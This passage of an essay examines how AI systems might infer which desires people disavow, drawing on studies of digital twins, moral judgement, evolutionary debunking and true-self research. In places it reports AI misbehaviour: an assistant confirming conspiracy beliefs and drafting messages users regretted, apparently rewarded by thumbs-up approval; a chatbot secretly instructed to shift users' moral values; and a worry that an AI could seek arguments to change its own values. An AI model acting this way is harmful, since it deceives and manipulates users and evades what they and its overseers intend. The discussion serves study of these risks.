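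Most of the protection therefore comes from bounded influence. At each time t, the system compares the person's expected preferences under its own policy, π, with those under a baseline policy, π₀. The distance between them, Δ(t), must stay below one limit at every moment, and its sum over the whole period must stay below another. This resembles the penalty from 2022, but preferences in this model include a person's identity and values as well as her tastes, so a change in what the woman thinks of her craving could count towards these limits.

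The result depends on the baseline. The paper suggests that the right comparison may be minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. It acknowledges that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when someone's current path involves addiction, discrimination or violence. Without intervention, the smoker would probably keep smoking, and a tight limit could prevent a system from helping him lose the desire. The paper describes the baseline and the limits as normative commitments that designers would have to make explicit.

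### Approval and regret in practice

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports an experiment in which people had short, supportive conversations with an AI or another person. AI did better than humans mainly among people who had wanted to talk to an AI. Analysis with a language model showed no significant difference in empathy between the AI's replies to people who had chosen it and to people who had not. AI support also shifted people's preferences, even when they had not chosen it. If such a shift favoured AI, it could raise later ratings without any improvement in the support.

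*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, to find those that might distort a user's beliefs, or lead the user to adopt the assistant's moral judgements or act against their own values. Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

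The researchers then examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Interactions with a moderate or severe risk of any of these harms got a thumbs up more often than average. Sharma and colleagues suggest that this may show a weakness in training assistants on short-term approval, though it could also mean that people really like to defer. They also tested a preference model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer and helps developers train assistants. On 360 prompts designed to invite such harmful answers, selecting answers with the model did not make harmful ones much more or less common.

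In one group of about 50 cases with signs that the harm had already happened, users had sent messages that the assistant had drafted or coached, often to partners, former partners or relatives. Many quickly regretted it, and some wrote "It wasn't me" or said they should have trusted their own intuition. Users gave conversations with signs of this kind of harm a thumbs up much less often than average.

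In another group of about 50 cases, users had adopted false beliefs that the assistant had confirmed, such as elaborate conspiracy theories. Some had ended relationships or lost money as a result. Most users in the group indicated that they still held the beliefs, rather than expressing regret. Conversations with signs that the user had adopted false beliefs received a thumbs up more often than average.

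The study compares different conversations, so it doesn't show the same people approving of something and later regretting it. It could detect regret only if users expressed it in the same conversation, and users who rate conversations may not be typical. But it suggests that a measure of regret would have a good chance of catching the messages, because those users still had the values they judged the messages by. The measure would probably miss the conspiracy theories, because the users who believed them were still satisfied.

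## Predicting verdicts on evolved tastes

Even an AI system that never influenced anyone would have to predict which desires people disavow. Humour, music, sugar cravings, jealousy and morbid curiosity (an interest in death, violence and danger) would make a good test. All five may be accidental by-products of evolution, but people seem to judge them very differently. Jealousy is more an emotion than a taste, but it comes with an object-level preference, such as wanting a partner to stop seeing a former lover.

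### Where the tastes come from

According to one theory, the pleasure of a joke is a by-product of the pleasure of catching one's own mistaken assumptions. Music may be a by-product of hearing, speech and emotion, although some researchers think selection favoured it directly because singing together helped groups bond. The craving for sugar is more clearly a leftover from an earlier environment. Jealousy may have helped people's ancestors keep a partner or avoid raising a rival's child, and it persists in couples who never wanted children.

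Morbid curiosity may have begun as a way to learn about threats. Some animals learn about predators by approaching to look at them, at the risk of being eaten. People can learn about dangers more safely by imagining them or listening to stories, and may enjoy horror films as a by-product.

Researchers know much more about how strongly people have these tastes than about whether people want them. Scrivner (2021) developed a 24-item questionnaire to measure morbid curiosity, and gave 137 people a choice between morbid information and something more ordinary. Their scores on the questionnaire explained 53% of the variation in what they chose. *Choosing the negative* also reports an experiment in which people sometimes sought out pictures of death, violence or harm. A system could use data like these to predict fairly well who will click on a murder story, but not which of those people will wish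 they hadn't wanted to.

The nearest thing to a verdict on morbid curiosity comes from anatomists, who were judging their audiences' curiosity rather than their own. All the anatomists interviewed in *Exploring the relationship between entertainment and education in anatomy public engagement* disliked appealing to this curiosity because they feared that doing so trivialised their subject and disrespected people who had donated their bodies.

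Nobody seems to have surveyed people on whether they would rather lose their morbid curiosity, jealousy, sense of humour or love of music. There is a little more evidence about food, but participants in the experience-sampling studies reported whether they had resisted a desire, not whether they wanted to be rid of it.

### Four methods and one person

The woman who loves jokes and hates her sugar craving can serve as an example in place of the missing data. Suppose she also loves music and wants to keep loving it. She gets jealous when her husband meets his ex-wife for coffee, and would like to be much less jealous, though she would find it a bit sad to feel no jealousy. She listens to podcasts about real murders while she washes the dishes. They don't interfere with anything, but she is ashamed of being entertained by other families' grief and would gladly take a pill to lose the taste.

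The table applies four methods to her. Her verdicts are invented, so a mismatch shows how a method can fail but not how often it would.

| Taste | Her verdict | Trust the reflective system | Discard what conflicts with goals | Follow stated ideals | Reweight by meta-preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jokes | Keep | Discard, because laughter is automatic | Keep, because they rarely get in her way | Weaken, because documentaries sound more serious | Keep, because she is glad to like them |
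| Music | Keep | Discard, because the pleasure is mostly automatic | Keep, because it rarely gets in her way | Keep, because it sounds respectable | Keep, because she is glad to like it |
| Sugar craving | Discard | Discard, because it is automatic | Discard, because it threatens her health | Discard, because health sounds better | Weaken or discard, depending on the rule |
| Jealousy | Weaken | Discard, because it is automatic | Discard, because it causes quarrels | Discard, because few people call it an ideal | Weaken, because she wants less of it |
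| Murder podcasts | Discard | Discard, because the fascination is automatic | Keep, because they cost her nothing | Discard, because they sound ghoulish | Weaken or discard, depending on the rule |

A system that trusted only the reflective side of the two-system model would be right about the sugar and the podcasts, but it would also reject her taste for jokes, because laughter is rarely deliberate. Her reflective side probably values laughter too, but to use that fact, the system would need to know what she thinks of laughter on reflection, which is the verdict it was supposed to predict. The method can also wrongly trust unwelcome desires, because people pursue some of them deliberately, as when jealousy leads her to spend an hour going through her husband's phone bill line by line.

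The goal-conflict method rejects only tastes that interfere with a person's goals, so it keeps the podcasts, but people can be embarrassed by harmless tastes too. Designers could fix this by counting "not enjoying other people's grief" as one of her goals, but that goal is about which tastes she has, so it is itself a meta-preference. The method also has no obvious way to keep only part of a desire. Her jealousy causes quarrels, but a system couldn't tell from the quarrels that she wants to keep a little of it.

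Stated ideals predict her verdict on the podcasts better, because she is ashamed of them and would say so. But she might give the respectable answer about everything else too. For jealousy, much would depend on the wording. She would say no if the system asked whether she would ideally be jealous, but if it asked how jealous she would ideally be, from 0 to 100, she might say 10, which is much closer to her verdict.

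Reweighting matches her verdicts best, but this is less impressive than it looks because the method started with those verdicts. A fairer test would hide her verdict on the podcasts and have the system predict it from her views on the other four tastes. She doesn't mention murder or grief in those views, so the system would need a more general meta-preference that covers tastes she has never discussed, perhaps a dislike of being governed by evolutionary accidents.

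### Whether an accidental origin matters

Suppose someone says, "I don't want to be pushed around by leftovers from the Stone Age." If that is a good reason to discard a craving for sugar, it is an equally good reason to discard a love of jokes and music. In a scheme that adds and subtracts weights, an objection to every accidental taste lowers each one by the same amount, so it can't change whether jokes rank above sugar. People who keep one and drop the other must be using something else to tell them apart.

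Whether a taste is a leftover, which once had a use, or a by-product, which never had one of its own, doesn't seem to reliably predict whether people disavow it. The distinction would explain why someone keeps a taste for music and disavows one for sugar, but it fails in other cases. Couples who use contraception deliberately prevent the result that made sexual desire useful to evolution, yet few of them wish the desire away. A tune that gets stuck in someone's head for three days is probably a by-product of useful kinds of memory, and most people would be happy to be rid of it.

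Her verdicts also don't seem to depend on the evolutionary story behind her tastes, which few people know. If researchers proved that humour had evolved to attract mates, she would presumably love jokes as much as before and be just as glad that she does. If they proved that craving sugar still helped people to have more children, she would still want to stop thinking about biscuits.

The strongest case for caring about origins concerns moral values. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, discuss evolutionary debunking arguments, which use the origin of a value to challenge people's grounds for holding it. In one of their examples, you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true by coincidence, but you are no longer justified in holding it, because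 the process that produced it had nothing to do with whether it was true. According to the debunking arguments, natural selection likewise shaped people's values without tracking which values are correct, so people aren't justified in holding them.

Philosophers have aimed such arguments at particular values, including retribution, selfishness and favouring humans over other animals, and sometimes at morality as a whole. Dale and Saad call the standing of these arguments "extremely controversial", but think the arguments matter for AI even if unsound, because they can affect how confident people should be in different moral views. The arguments might lead designers to remove some values from an AI system's target, reweight others, or take seriously some moral views that had seemed too implausible to consider.

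Even a system that only served people's preferences might have to consider arguments that an accidental origin counts against a taste, because people could want it to. The origin would then matter because the person had a meta-preference against tastes that arose that way. Someone might sincerely want to be rid of every desire that she can trace to an evolutionary accident, and the system should then believe her. But it should also check that she realises this could affect her sense of humour.

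The main reply is that a taste isn't meant to be correct in the way that a moral belief is. Dale and Saad point out that debunking arguments don't undermine etiquette, because people's attitudes determine what is polite, and different attitudes would have made different things polite. Humour seems similar. If people had evolved to laugh at other things, those things would have been funny to them, and they wouldn't have been mistaken.

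The comparison is imperfect. Dale and Saad describe a theory on which moral facts are whatever people would accept after reflecting with full information. Suppose someone believes wasting food is always wrong, but would give up this belief if they reflected and knew how it had evolved. On that theory, the evolutionary facts are evidence against their belief, even though morality depends on people's attitudes. Similarly, the woman might care less about her craving for biscuits once she understood why she had it. But her reaction would be what counted against the craving, and the system would have to predict it. She could hear a similar explanation of why she likes jokes and just find it interesting.

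Knowing a desire's evolutionary origin is more useful for correcting the beliefs that come with it. If a woman takes her afternoon craving for sugar as a sign that her body needs it, learning that the craving evolved in conditions of scarcity gives her a reason to doubt this. If she is jealous because she feels sure that her husband is about to leave, it might help to know that evolution could have favoured people who suspected this more often than they were right to. Laughing at a joke involves no such prediction, so there is less to correct.

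People may also care about where a taste came from if someone else deliberately instilled it. A man who learned that a drinks company had spent years teaching him to associate its product with friendship might want to stop liking the drink for that reason alone, even if it was harmless. No one gave him his evolved tastes in order to profit from them. If people are more willing to disown a planted taste than an accidental one, a system that grouped all unchosen tastes together would fail to predict that difference.

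A system that took debunking too far could do real damage. Dale and Saad imagine an AI trained to respond to the argument that people favour their own species because of tribal instincts. It might then discard everything else that comes from those instincts, perhaps including the importance of friends and family. They also worry that a system could seek out arguments that would give it the values it preferred. People can do this too. For example, a man who wants to leave his wife could easily find an evolutionary explanation of loyalty and use it to dismiss his own.

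For these reasons, Dale and Saad would rather have a system change its values too little than too much. A safe AI that responded badly to a debunking argument could become dangerous, whereas responding well would not make a dangerous AI safe. They suggest giving power to a "parliament" of AI models with different outlooks, which could act only if most or all of them agreed. At least one member would probably object to removing people's sense of humour. The proposal assumes that waiting is usually safer than acting. Dale and Saad accept that this is false in some situations, such as driving on a motorway, but they are concerned with catastrophes, where the assumption is more plausible. The woman has asked for help with her craving, so a system that did nothing would also get her verdict wrong.

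### What might separate jokes from sugar

If accidental origin isn't the deciding feature, several others could be. The table compares the woman's five tastes on four of them.

| Taste | Her verdict | Harms her other aims | Enjoyable | Part of how she sees herself | Shared with people she likes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jokes | Keep | Rarely | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Music | Keep | Rarely | Yes | Yes | Often |
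| Sugar craving | Discard | Yes | Only when she gives in | No | Rarely |
| Jealousy | Weaken | Yes | No | A little | No |
| Murder podcasts | Discard | No | Yes | No | No |

Her sense of who she is and her ties to other people both fit these verdicts well. But five tastes are far too few to show which explanation is right, and each explanation fails in other cases.

Harm to other aims is probably the most obvious sign that people will disavow a desire. It explains the sugar and the jealousy, but not the podcasts. People also want to keep some attachments that badly interfere with their other aims. Parents lose sleep and money, and often promotions, because they love their child, but hardly any of them would take a pill to love the child less.

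Enjoyment counts in a taste's favour, and she would have little reason to keep music if it bored her. But enjoyment doesn't explain why she wants to lose her taste for the podcasts, which she enjoys. It also doesn't explain why many people would refuse a pill that made them unable to grieve for their parents, since grief is one of the worst feelings they will ever have.

Identity may be the best predictor of the four, but its success can be trivial, because asking whether a taste belongs to the person someone wants to be is very close to asking for her verdict on it. A more independent question would be whether the taste belongs to the person she is now. That question can lead to the wrong prediction, though, since a man may see his bad temper as a central part of who he is and still long to be calmer.

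Ties to other people help to explain why laughter and music seem so different from sugar. A pill that removed a woman's sense of humour would change how she gets on with her family, who would still laugh at things she no longer found funny. But a smoker may want to quit even if his best friends at work are the people he smokes with. Jealousy also involves other people, but it mostly harms those relationships.

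A statistical model trained on people's verdicts on many tastes could learn how much each feature matters. It might also show that people differ in which features they use. The interviews about respect provide some evidence of this. Blair and colleagues identified twelve features that participants used to judge an agent's behaviour, and only two of the 21 participants used exactly the same set. If verdicts on tastes vary this much, a single formula for everyone would often be wrong, and a system would have to learn about each person.

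### How well language models predict individuals

Language models are the obvious candidates for predicting these verdicts, because they contain a lot of information about how people talk about their desires. Researchers have built "digital twins", models that use information about a particular person to predict that person's answers to new questions. The twins' scores can look very good.

*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) summarises a 2024 project by Park and colleagues in which twins built from interviews scored 83% on questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes. Adding survey answers raised this to 86%, compared with 74% for twins given only demographic details. The researchers normalised these scores by dividing the twins' accuracy by how often people repeated their own answers later. The interview-based twins did less well on economic games, at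 66%.

The largest public set of digital twins, Twin-2K-500, covers 2,058 Americans who each answered more than 500 questions. The basic twins predicted people's answers with 71.7% accuracy. That is about 88% of the accuracy achieved by using people's own earlier answers as the prediction, which implies that those were about 82% accurate. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) tested a small model, GPT-5.4-nano, on the same people, using a stricter measure that counted only exact matches. Giving the model a learned selection of each person's relevant answers, instead of the whole survey, raised its accuracy from 57% to 62% in one round of questions and from 56% to 63% in another.

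A model can predict verdicts accurately without distinguishing between individuals. Suppose that 90% of people want to keep their sense of humour and 60% want to lose their sugar craving. A program that predicted the majority verdict for everyone would be right 75% of the time across the two questions. But it would give the same answers for a woman who hates her craving as for one who enjoys a weekly ice cream.

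This seems to be a real problem for digital twins. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1-mini's predictions for twelve psychology experiments from the Twin-2K-500 data. For each experiment, they calculated the correlation between the twins' answers and the real people's answers within each condition. A correlation of 1 would mean that the twins perfectly tracked who gave higher or lower answers, and 0 that they didn't track this at all. The median across the experiments was 0.028. In an experiment on framing, where people respond differently to the same choice when it is worded differently, the twins' average effect was fairly close to the human one (0.94 standard deviations, compared with 0.76), but the correlation was 0.003.

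Quirks like framing effects may not be very stable within a person, which would have made them hard to predict with the twins. Wang and colleagues therefore tried a more favourable case, Americans' attitudes towards the two main political parties, where each person's own party should help with prediction. The best of six models, GPT-5.4, reached an average correlation of 0.22, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation between people. Verdicts on cravings might be easier to predict than quirks or party attitudes, since many people have thought about their cravings for years, but nobody has shown this.

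*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about personality questionnaires. Many models' predictions had small average errors but stayed close to typical scores. GPT-4 showed the clearest signs of tracking differences between individuals, though these signs were still limited.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), a study of moral choices, shows that the difficulty isn't always a lack of information. It used data from 132 people who each made 40 choices about which of two patients should receive a kidney. The researchers gave several models 20 of each person's choices and had them predict the other 20. Guessing would score about 50%.

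| Method | Accuracy with 20 examples |
|---|---|
| Eight language models | 51–64% |
| Decision tree for each person | 77% |
| Small neural network for each person | 82% |

The language models did about as well without any examples, at 54–64%. The simpler programs learned a lot from the same examples, so the examples contained useful information. The language models included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are now old, and current ones may learn more from a few choices. The task also suited simple programs because a few numbers describe each patient, and jokes and jealousy would be harder to describe that way.

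Models probably do best where people agree. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) found that language models' judgements of real moral dilemmas closely matched people's when human consensus was strong. A model could therefore be reliable about whether people want to keep their taste for music but unreliable about whether they want to keep an interest in murder. Designers may also be unable to guess where it will fail. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), 68 academics, managers, students and others forecast the results of five experiments, and they consistently predicted people's responses better than those of the people's digital twins.

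### Predicting what people would think after reflection

A system may have to predict a verdict that the person hasn't reached yet. Some of the change between a first answer and a later one is noise. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people to make choices about kidney patients in three to five sessions, repeating six of the choices several times. On average, people departed from their usual answer to a repeated choice 6–20% of the time, and more often when the choice was difficult. A system that always predicted a person's usual answer would be wrong equally often.

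Simple prediction models had error rates 5–16% higher for people whose answers and apparent reasoning were both unstable. Some participants seemed to settle on fewer considerations over time, while others seemed to vary more or less at random. Keswani and colleagues think a system should follow legitimate changes of mind and ignore those due to tiredness or inattention, but choices alone often don't reveal which kind of change has occurred.

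Conversation can also change people's opinions. *DeliberationBench* (2026) measured people's views on 65 policy questions before and after they talked to a language model. On a 0-to-10 scale, views moved by an average of 0.94 points on one set of questions and 1.30 on another. The study did not test whether a model could forecast these changes. They would be hard to forecast from averages if reflection moves people in different directions. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) found something like this in three large events where members of the public discussed policy, with people changing places relative to one another instead of all shifting together.

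The interviews about respect and self-driving cars come closest to predicting considered judgements, though Blair and colleagues had no earlier judgements to compare them with. No published study seems to have tested whether a model can predict which of their own desires people disavow.

### A test of disavowal

Such a test would be fairly cheap. It could work like this:

1. A thousand people consider forty tastes, including the five above. For each taste they have, they say whether they would use a safe pill to lose it, use one to weaken it, or keep it as it is. They can also say that they have no opinion. They rate how strong and enjoyable the taste is, and how much it interferes with their lives.
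2. A week later, a random half of them write down reasons for and against wanting each taste. The other half do an unrelated task. Everyone then gives their verdicts again.
3. A model sees a person's answers about thirty of the tastes and predicts their verdicts on the other ten, both before and after reflection.
4. The researchers keep some people, and some tastes, entirely out of the model's training data, and test it on those too.

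The group with the unrelated task shows how much verdicts change without any reflection. Giving a verdict may make people stick to it, so a few hundred more people could skip the first round. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) offers a partial model for the second step. It measured opinions before and after reflection, and again after a group discussion, and found that people reconsidered more when an AI guided their reflection than when they did a fixed exercise or none.

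Using an AI guide would be risky here, because people might adopt the guide's verdicts instead of forming their own. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people discussed moral scenarios with a chatbot that had secret instructions to change their judgements. Their judgements changed, and the effect was larger two weeks later. Participants didn't notice the chatbot's intent, and a neutral chatbot produced no change. Written reasons for and against would be safer, though researchers should still check whether their order affects the result.

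The most important baseline for judging the model's accuracy is to predict the most common verdict on each taste for everyone. Suppose 60% of people want to lose their sugar craving, and people give the same verdict 85% of the time when asked again. A model that was right 70% of the time would cover 10 of the 25 points between that baseline and predicting from each person's earlier answer. For a taste that the researchers kept out of training, the model wouldn't have the most common verdict, so its predictions for individuals should also have to beat its own guess at that verdict.

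The other baseline predicts that people disavow the tastes doctors rate as unhealthy. It would do well on the woman in the example, getting her jokes, music and sugar right and the podcasts wrong. Its result on jealousy would depend on the doctors' rating. The goal-conflict method does no better on her. A model could score well just by learning the health rule, so the forty tastes should include harmless ones that many people are ashamed of, and unhealthy ones that many people are glad to have, such as a love of motorcycles or an occasional cigar.

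The researchers should also test small statistical models, because they did well on the kidney choices. If participants also rate how strongly they approve or disapprove of each taste, the researchers should test Armstrong's two ways of combining weights too. They should report how well every method identifies the people who differ from the average on each taste, because the average is easy to learn.

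The same test could show whether an accidental origin matters to people. Before the second round of verdicts, half the participants could read that music may be a by-product of speech and hearing, and the other half that it may have evolved to hold groups together. Serious researchers have defended both theories, so the test wouldn't require deceiving anyone. If the two groups were equally keen to keep music, its origin probably didn't affect their verdicts.

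## What the designer decides

A test like that might show which method best predicts people's verdicts, but its designers would first have chosen a pill as the measure of disavowal, a week as the gap between answers, and forty tastes to ask about. Anyone who builds a system to act on meta-preferences has to make more decisions of this kind, and can't base all of them on data about the person. Here are six, with what each could change for the woman who loves jokes and wishes she didn't crave sugar.

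| Decision | Some options | What it could change for her |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a preference | Choices, reflective judgements, labelled mental models | Whether her craving counts at all |
| When to read it | One afternoon, a week, several years | Whether the craving or her wish to lose it looks stronger |
| Which questions to ask | About biscuits, health, distraction, childhood treats | Which of her attitudes the system finds |
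| The order of levels | Meta-preferences first, or an average over all orders | Whether her wish can remove the craving or only weaken it |
| The default synthesis rule | A sum, or a smoothed minimum | Whether extra comfort can make up for losing her sense of humour |
| The exchange rate between desires and meta-preferences | Equal, or more for either | Whether she gets a biscuit |

The time of day when the system measures desires could reverse the result. Suppose that at four in the afternoon a person's craving has a weight of 60 and the wish to lose it has a weight of 20, while at nine in the morning the craving is at 10 and the wish at 50. Subtracting the wish from the craving leaves 40 in the afternoon and nothing in the morning, though both measurements are accurate. Armstrong considers averaging over a period, but a short period fits momentary urges too closely, and a long one leaves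 more room for manipulation and drift.

Edelman and colleagues point out that a system could ask someone to make infinitely many comparisons, so designers need some theory of what people value before they can choose a few. To find out whether a man values integrity, for instance, they might ask him to weigh truth against kindness, or ask about keeping promises under pressure. They would only think of those questions if they already had a fair idea of what integrity was. Similarly, a system that never asked about shame would probably not detect that someone disavows a harmless taste for murder podcasts.

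Armstrong tries to build in as little as possible, but he fixes the divisions between world preferences, identity preferences and meta-preferences in advance because he thinks getting them right is crucial. His procedure doesn't separate moral preferences from other preferences, or selfish ones from altruistic ones, unless the person does. He compares this approach to starting the design of a racing car with four wheels, a cockpit and a motor, and letting an AI finish it. He admits that it is somewhat arbitrary how strong a person's views about the procedure must be before they seriously change it.

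### How much a wish should count

The earlier calculations gave the craving a weight of 40 and the wish to lose it a weight of 30, which assumes that a unit of each counts equally. Suppose the designers instead multiply the weight of every meta-preference by a factor *k*. If the system applies meta-preferences first, the craving that remains is 40 − 30*k*, or zero if that is negative. The table shows the result for two snack decisions, one where a concern for health with a weight of 15 favours an apple, and one where the biscuits are harmless and nothing else affects the choice.

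| *k* | Craving left | Snack, with the health concern | Snack, if biscuits are harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 | Biscuit | Biscuit |
| 1 | 10 | Apple | Biscuit |
| 4/3 | 0 | Apple | No reason for either |
| 2 | 0 | Apple | No reason for either |

At any factor of 4/3 or more, the craving doesn't count at all, instead of just counting for less. When the health concern is included, the choice of snack changes at a factor of 5/6. The woman and what the system knows about her are the same in every row.

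A high factor also gives passing ideals more influence. Imagine another woman whose love of jokes has a weight of 40. She has never asked herself whether she is glad of it, but she has a faint wish, with a weight of 5, to be more serious. The weight on her love of jokes falls to 30 if *k* is 2 and to 0 if *k* is 8.

Designers could try to measure a person's own exchange rate, which is what Armstrong would ultimately use. Suppose the woman would pay $2 for a biscuit and $200 to lose the craving. Her wish is then worth a hundred biscuits, or just over three months' supply at one a day. The wish outweighs the craving if the system compares them over a month but not over a year, so someone has to choose the period.

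Designers could also fit *k* to what people say about the pill, using the test described above. That is probably the best available method for predicting such answers. But it makes those answers the standard for the weights, and designers could have chosen another, such as what people would say after a year without the craving.

### Is there a right answer to miss?

Armstrong accepts that his procedure constructs a reward function rather than discovering one. Some moral theories hold that there is a single correct function, but he says none of them gives an effective way to find it, and that it would be highly dangerous to proceed as if one did. He aims for an adequate result and hopes the details of the procedure won't matter much, because any sensible version should avoid disasters.

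Armstrong's example is an AI that ends all meaningful human contact because contact is sometimes painful. Most people have strong preferences against total loneliness, so a proper synthesis would reject that outcome, and he argues that a clever AI would see this as easily as we do. One reader objected that the AI's cleverness doesn't help if a separate algorithm does the synthesis. Armstrong replied that he meant an AI trying to approximate the ideal synthesis. That answers the objection, but the argument then depends on the ideal synthesis being a good one.

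This defence works much better for loneliness than for biscuits. No row of the table above describes a disaster. A system that left her with 25 units of craving and one that left her with none could both be adequate in Armstrong's sense, and we can tell only from her verdict which one represented her preferences correctly.

He insists on keeping the designers' judgements separate from the subject's. Designers should either let a person's views about the procedure change it automatically, or recognise that they are overriding those views. He thinks some overriding may be inevitable. That seems fair, since few people have such views, but the designers' recognition that they have overridden the woman does her little good if she doesn't know it too.

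Steiner goes further and argues that people are clusters of atoms that have preferences only according to some simplified model of what those atoms are doing. Once designers have chosen a type of model and a way of learning it, there are no "actual preferences" left for the AI to check itself against. In his view, the task was always to try to model people as they want to be modelled. Steiner finds this liberating, but thinks it may be bad public relations to begin every explanation by telling people that they don't have actual preferences. Someone replied with a gentler version, in which people's preferences are inconsistent and the AI should look for a good approximation that covers the contradictions.

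The type of model affects which values an AI infers. Steiner worries that if an AI looked for his values in whichever model best predicted the world, it might conclude that he wants to emit carbon dioxide, because he does so reliably. He would prefer a model in which ordinary human concepts are simple, even if it made worse predictions.

His standard is hard to apply from scratch because a system needs some model of the woman before it can find out how she wants to be modelled, and the designers have to supply that first model. Like Steiner, I wouldn't conclude that any model is acceptable. If someone offers her the pill, she will take it or refuse it, and a system that predicted the wrong choice has made a mistake, whether or not her brain contains a hidden list of preferences. But designers can't use this test to check whether her response to the pill deserved to be the standard.

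### Terrible meta-preferences

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI and philosophy, thinks Armstrong's approach takes too much for granted because it seems to assume that there are no moral facts independent of what people want. Dai is very uncertain about that. If there are such facts, and only the total amount of happiness matters, a future built from people's assorted preferences might devote only a small part of the universe's resources to what is truly valuable. Dai would consider that terrible. He would prefer not to commit to any theory about moral facts yet, and worries that Armstrong's approach would lock in people's values before anyone had worked out how to answer such questions.

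He also doubts that people's meta-preferences are good enough to rely on. He would be less concerned if the system served someone like the philosopher William MacAskill, but he thinks many people have terrible meta-preferences. People whose meta-preferences aren't terrible still differ from one another, and if there is a single moral truth, they can't all be right. MacAskill would be a hard case too, because he works out his values partly by doing philosophy, and a system that learned his meta-preferences correctly might have to learn to do philosophy as well. Armstrong expects that his procedure would instead produce a result that MacAskill could see the point of but would find ad hoc in places.

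Armstrong is willing to add some assumptions from moral realism, the view that there are moral facts, because he expects them to cause only a small shift between adequate outcomes. He would defer to a particular theory if someone had compelling reasons for it, but he thinks this very unlikely. When meta-preferences are terrible, he would give them less weight than preferences.

This would help Huckleberry Finn, whose sympathy for Jim was better than his belief that he ought to turn Jim in. But Huck didn't think his meta-preference was terrible, so somebody else would have to decide that it was and, in effect, lower *k* for him while leaving it alone for people whose ideals they approved of. Designers who thought abstinence was joyless could also lower *k* for a smoker who wanted to quit.

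The reply is also hard to reconcile with Armstrong's view that an evil person's reward function should reflect the evil. A procedure that is faithful to each person shouldn't give less weight to meta-preferences because the designers dislike them, since the result would then not be purely a synthesis of what the person wants.

Armstrong also has a narrower target, which he calls ignorant yet confident meta-preferences. Discounting these is easier to defend. If a woman wants to lose her taste for sugar because she believes it causes blindness within a year, designers can discount her wish without objecting to her values, and she would probably thank them. But plenty of terrible meta-preferences don't rest on a factual error. Armstrong has suggested dealing with one kind, people's wishes for others to be worse off, by removing those wishes later, when designers combine many people's reward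 functions. That leaves each individual's function alone and makes it easier to see where the designers intervened.

### Whose values make a "true self"

Designers may not be able to avoid such judgements by serving the person's true self and ignoring whatever is foreign to it. Psychologists have tested how people decide what belongs to someone else's true self, and the results cast doubt on this approach.

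In the first of three studies by Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014), 130 people read about characters who had changed and who differed from them in almost every way. One character had gone from mistreating ethnic minorities to treating them with respect, or the reverse. Participants said whether the change came from the character's true self, the deepest and most essential part, or from a surface self learned from other people. They chose the true self more often when the change was morally good. In the second study, 201 people judged changes that liberals or conservatives tend to approve of, and their answers depended on their own politics.

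The effects in the first study were suspiciously large for such a small sample. Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated both studies with 803 Americans. On average, participants attributed 2.72 of four good changes to the true self, 2.14 of four bad ones and 1.46 of four neutral ones, such as switching to a different kind of computer. The overall effect was clear, but about half the original size.

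One of the stories was about alcoholism, so it resembles Frankfurt's examples of addicts. By the published counts, about 65% of people thought a change for the better came from the true self, while only 35% thought a change for the worse did. Not every story fit this pattern. When a boss changed, 44% attributed an improvement to the true self and 59% attributed a deterioration to it, and a story about a romantic partner showed no clear difference.

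Participants rated, on a nine-point scale, how far each political change resulted from the person's true self emerging. Liberals were expected to favour changes such as a sexist becoming egalitarian, and conservatives were expected to favour changes such as an atheist becoming religious.

| Participants | Changes expected to appeal to liberals | Changes expected to appeal to conservatives |
|---|---|---|
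| 414 liberals | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| 218 conservatives | 5.57 | 6.63 |

This effect was much larger than in the original study. Lee and Feldman did not repeat the third study, in which Newman and colleagues found the same tendency whether the behaviour came from a belief or a feeling.

*Consistent Belief in a Good True Self*, by De Freitas, Sarkissian and colleagues, describes a related experiment that comes closest to disavowal. Participants read about a man who believed that homosexuality was wrong but wanted to sleep with other men. Liberals were more likely to attribute the desire to his true self, while conservatives were more likely to attribute the belief to it. A post from Oxford's Uehiro Centre discusses a similar man, Pierpont, who disapproves of his homosexual urges because of what his church taught him. According to the post, the public tends to think the urges show who he truly is,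 while most philosophers say that people are defined by the commitments they endorse. Two designers could therefore build systems that treated Pierpont in opposite ways, each sincerely believing that their system helped him be himself.

People don't seem to notice that they treat the morally better desire as the authentic one. The online supplement to *The Head, Heart, and Soul* reports a study of conflicts between gut feeling and careful thought, with about 1,200 participants. In some of the conflicts, one side favoured doing something bad, such as stealing a sandwich. When gut feeling favoured the bad act, an estimated 51% of participants said that careful thought reflected the person's authentic preference, and 15% said that gut feeling did. When careful thought favoured it, 46% chose gut feeling and 15% chose careful thought. About a third said that the authentic preference was to do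 the right thing. But when researchers asked a separate group of 199 people what reveals a true preference in moral decisions generally, most chose gut instinct and only about 6% chose what most people would call good or right.

De Freitas and colleagues found this tendency in Russia, Singapore and Colombia as well as the United States, and among people with a low opinion of humanity. In their review of this research, *The True Self*, Strohminger, Knobe and Newman know of only one way to remove it, telling participants outright that the character's true self is bad. They also report that people are more likely to assign a trait to the true self if it is positive, even when the trait has nothing to do with morality. That makes it plausible that the tendency affects judgements about humour and sugar, though these experiments mostly concerned moral conduct.

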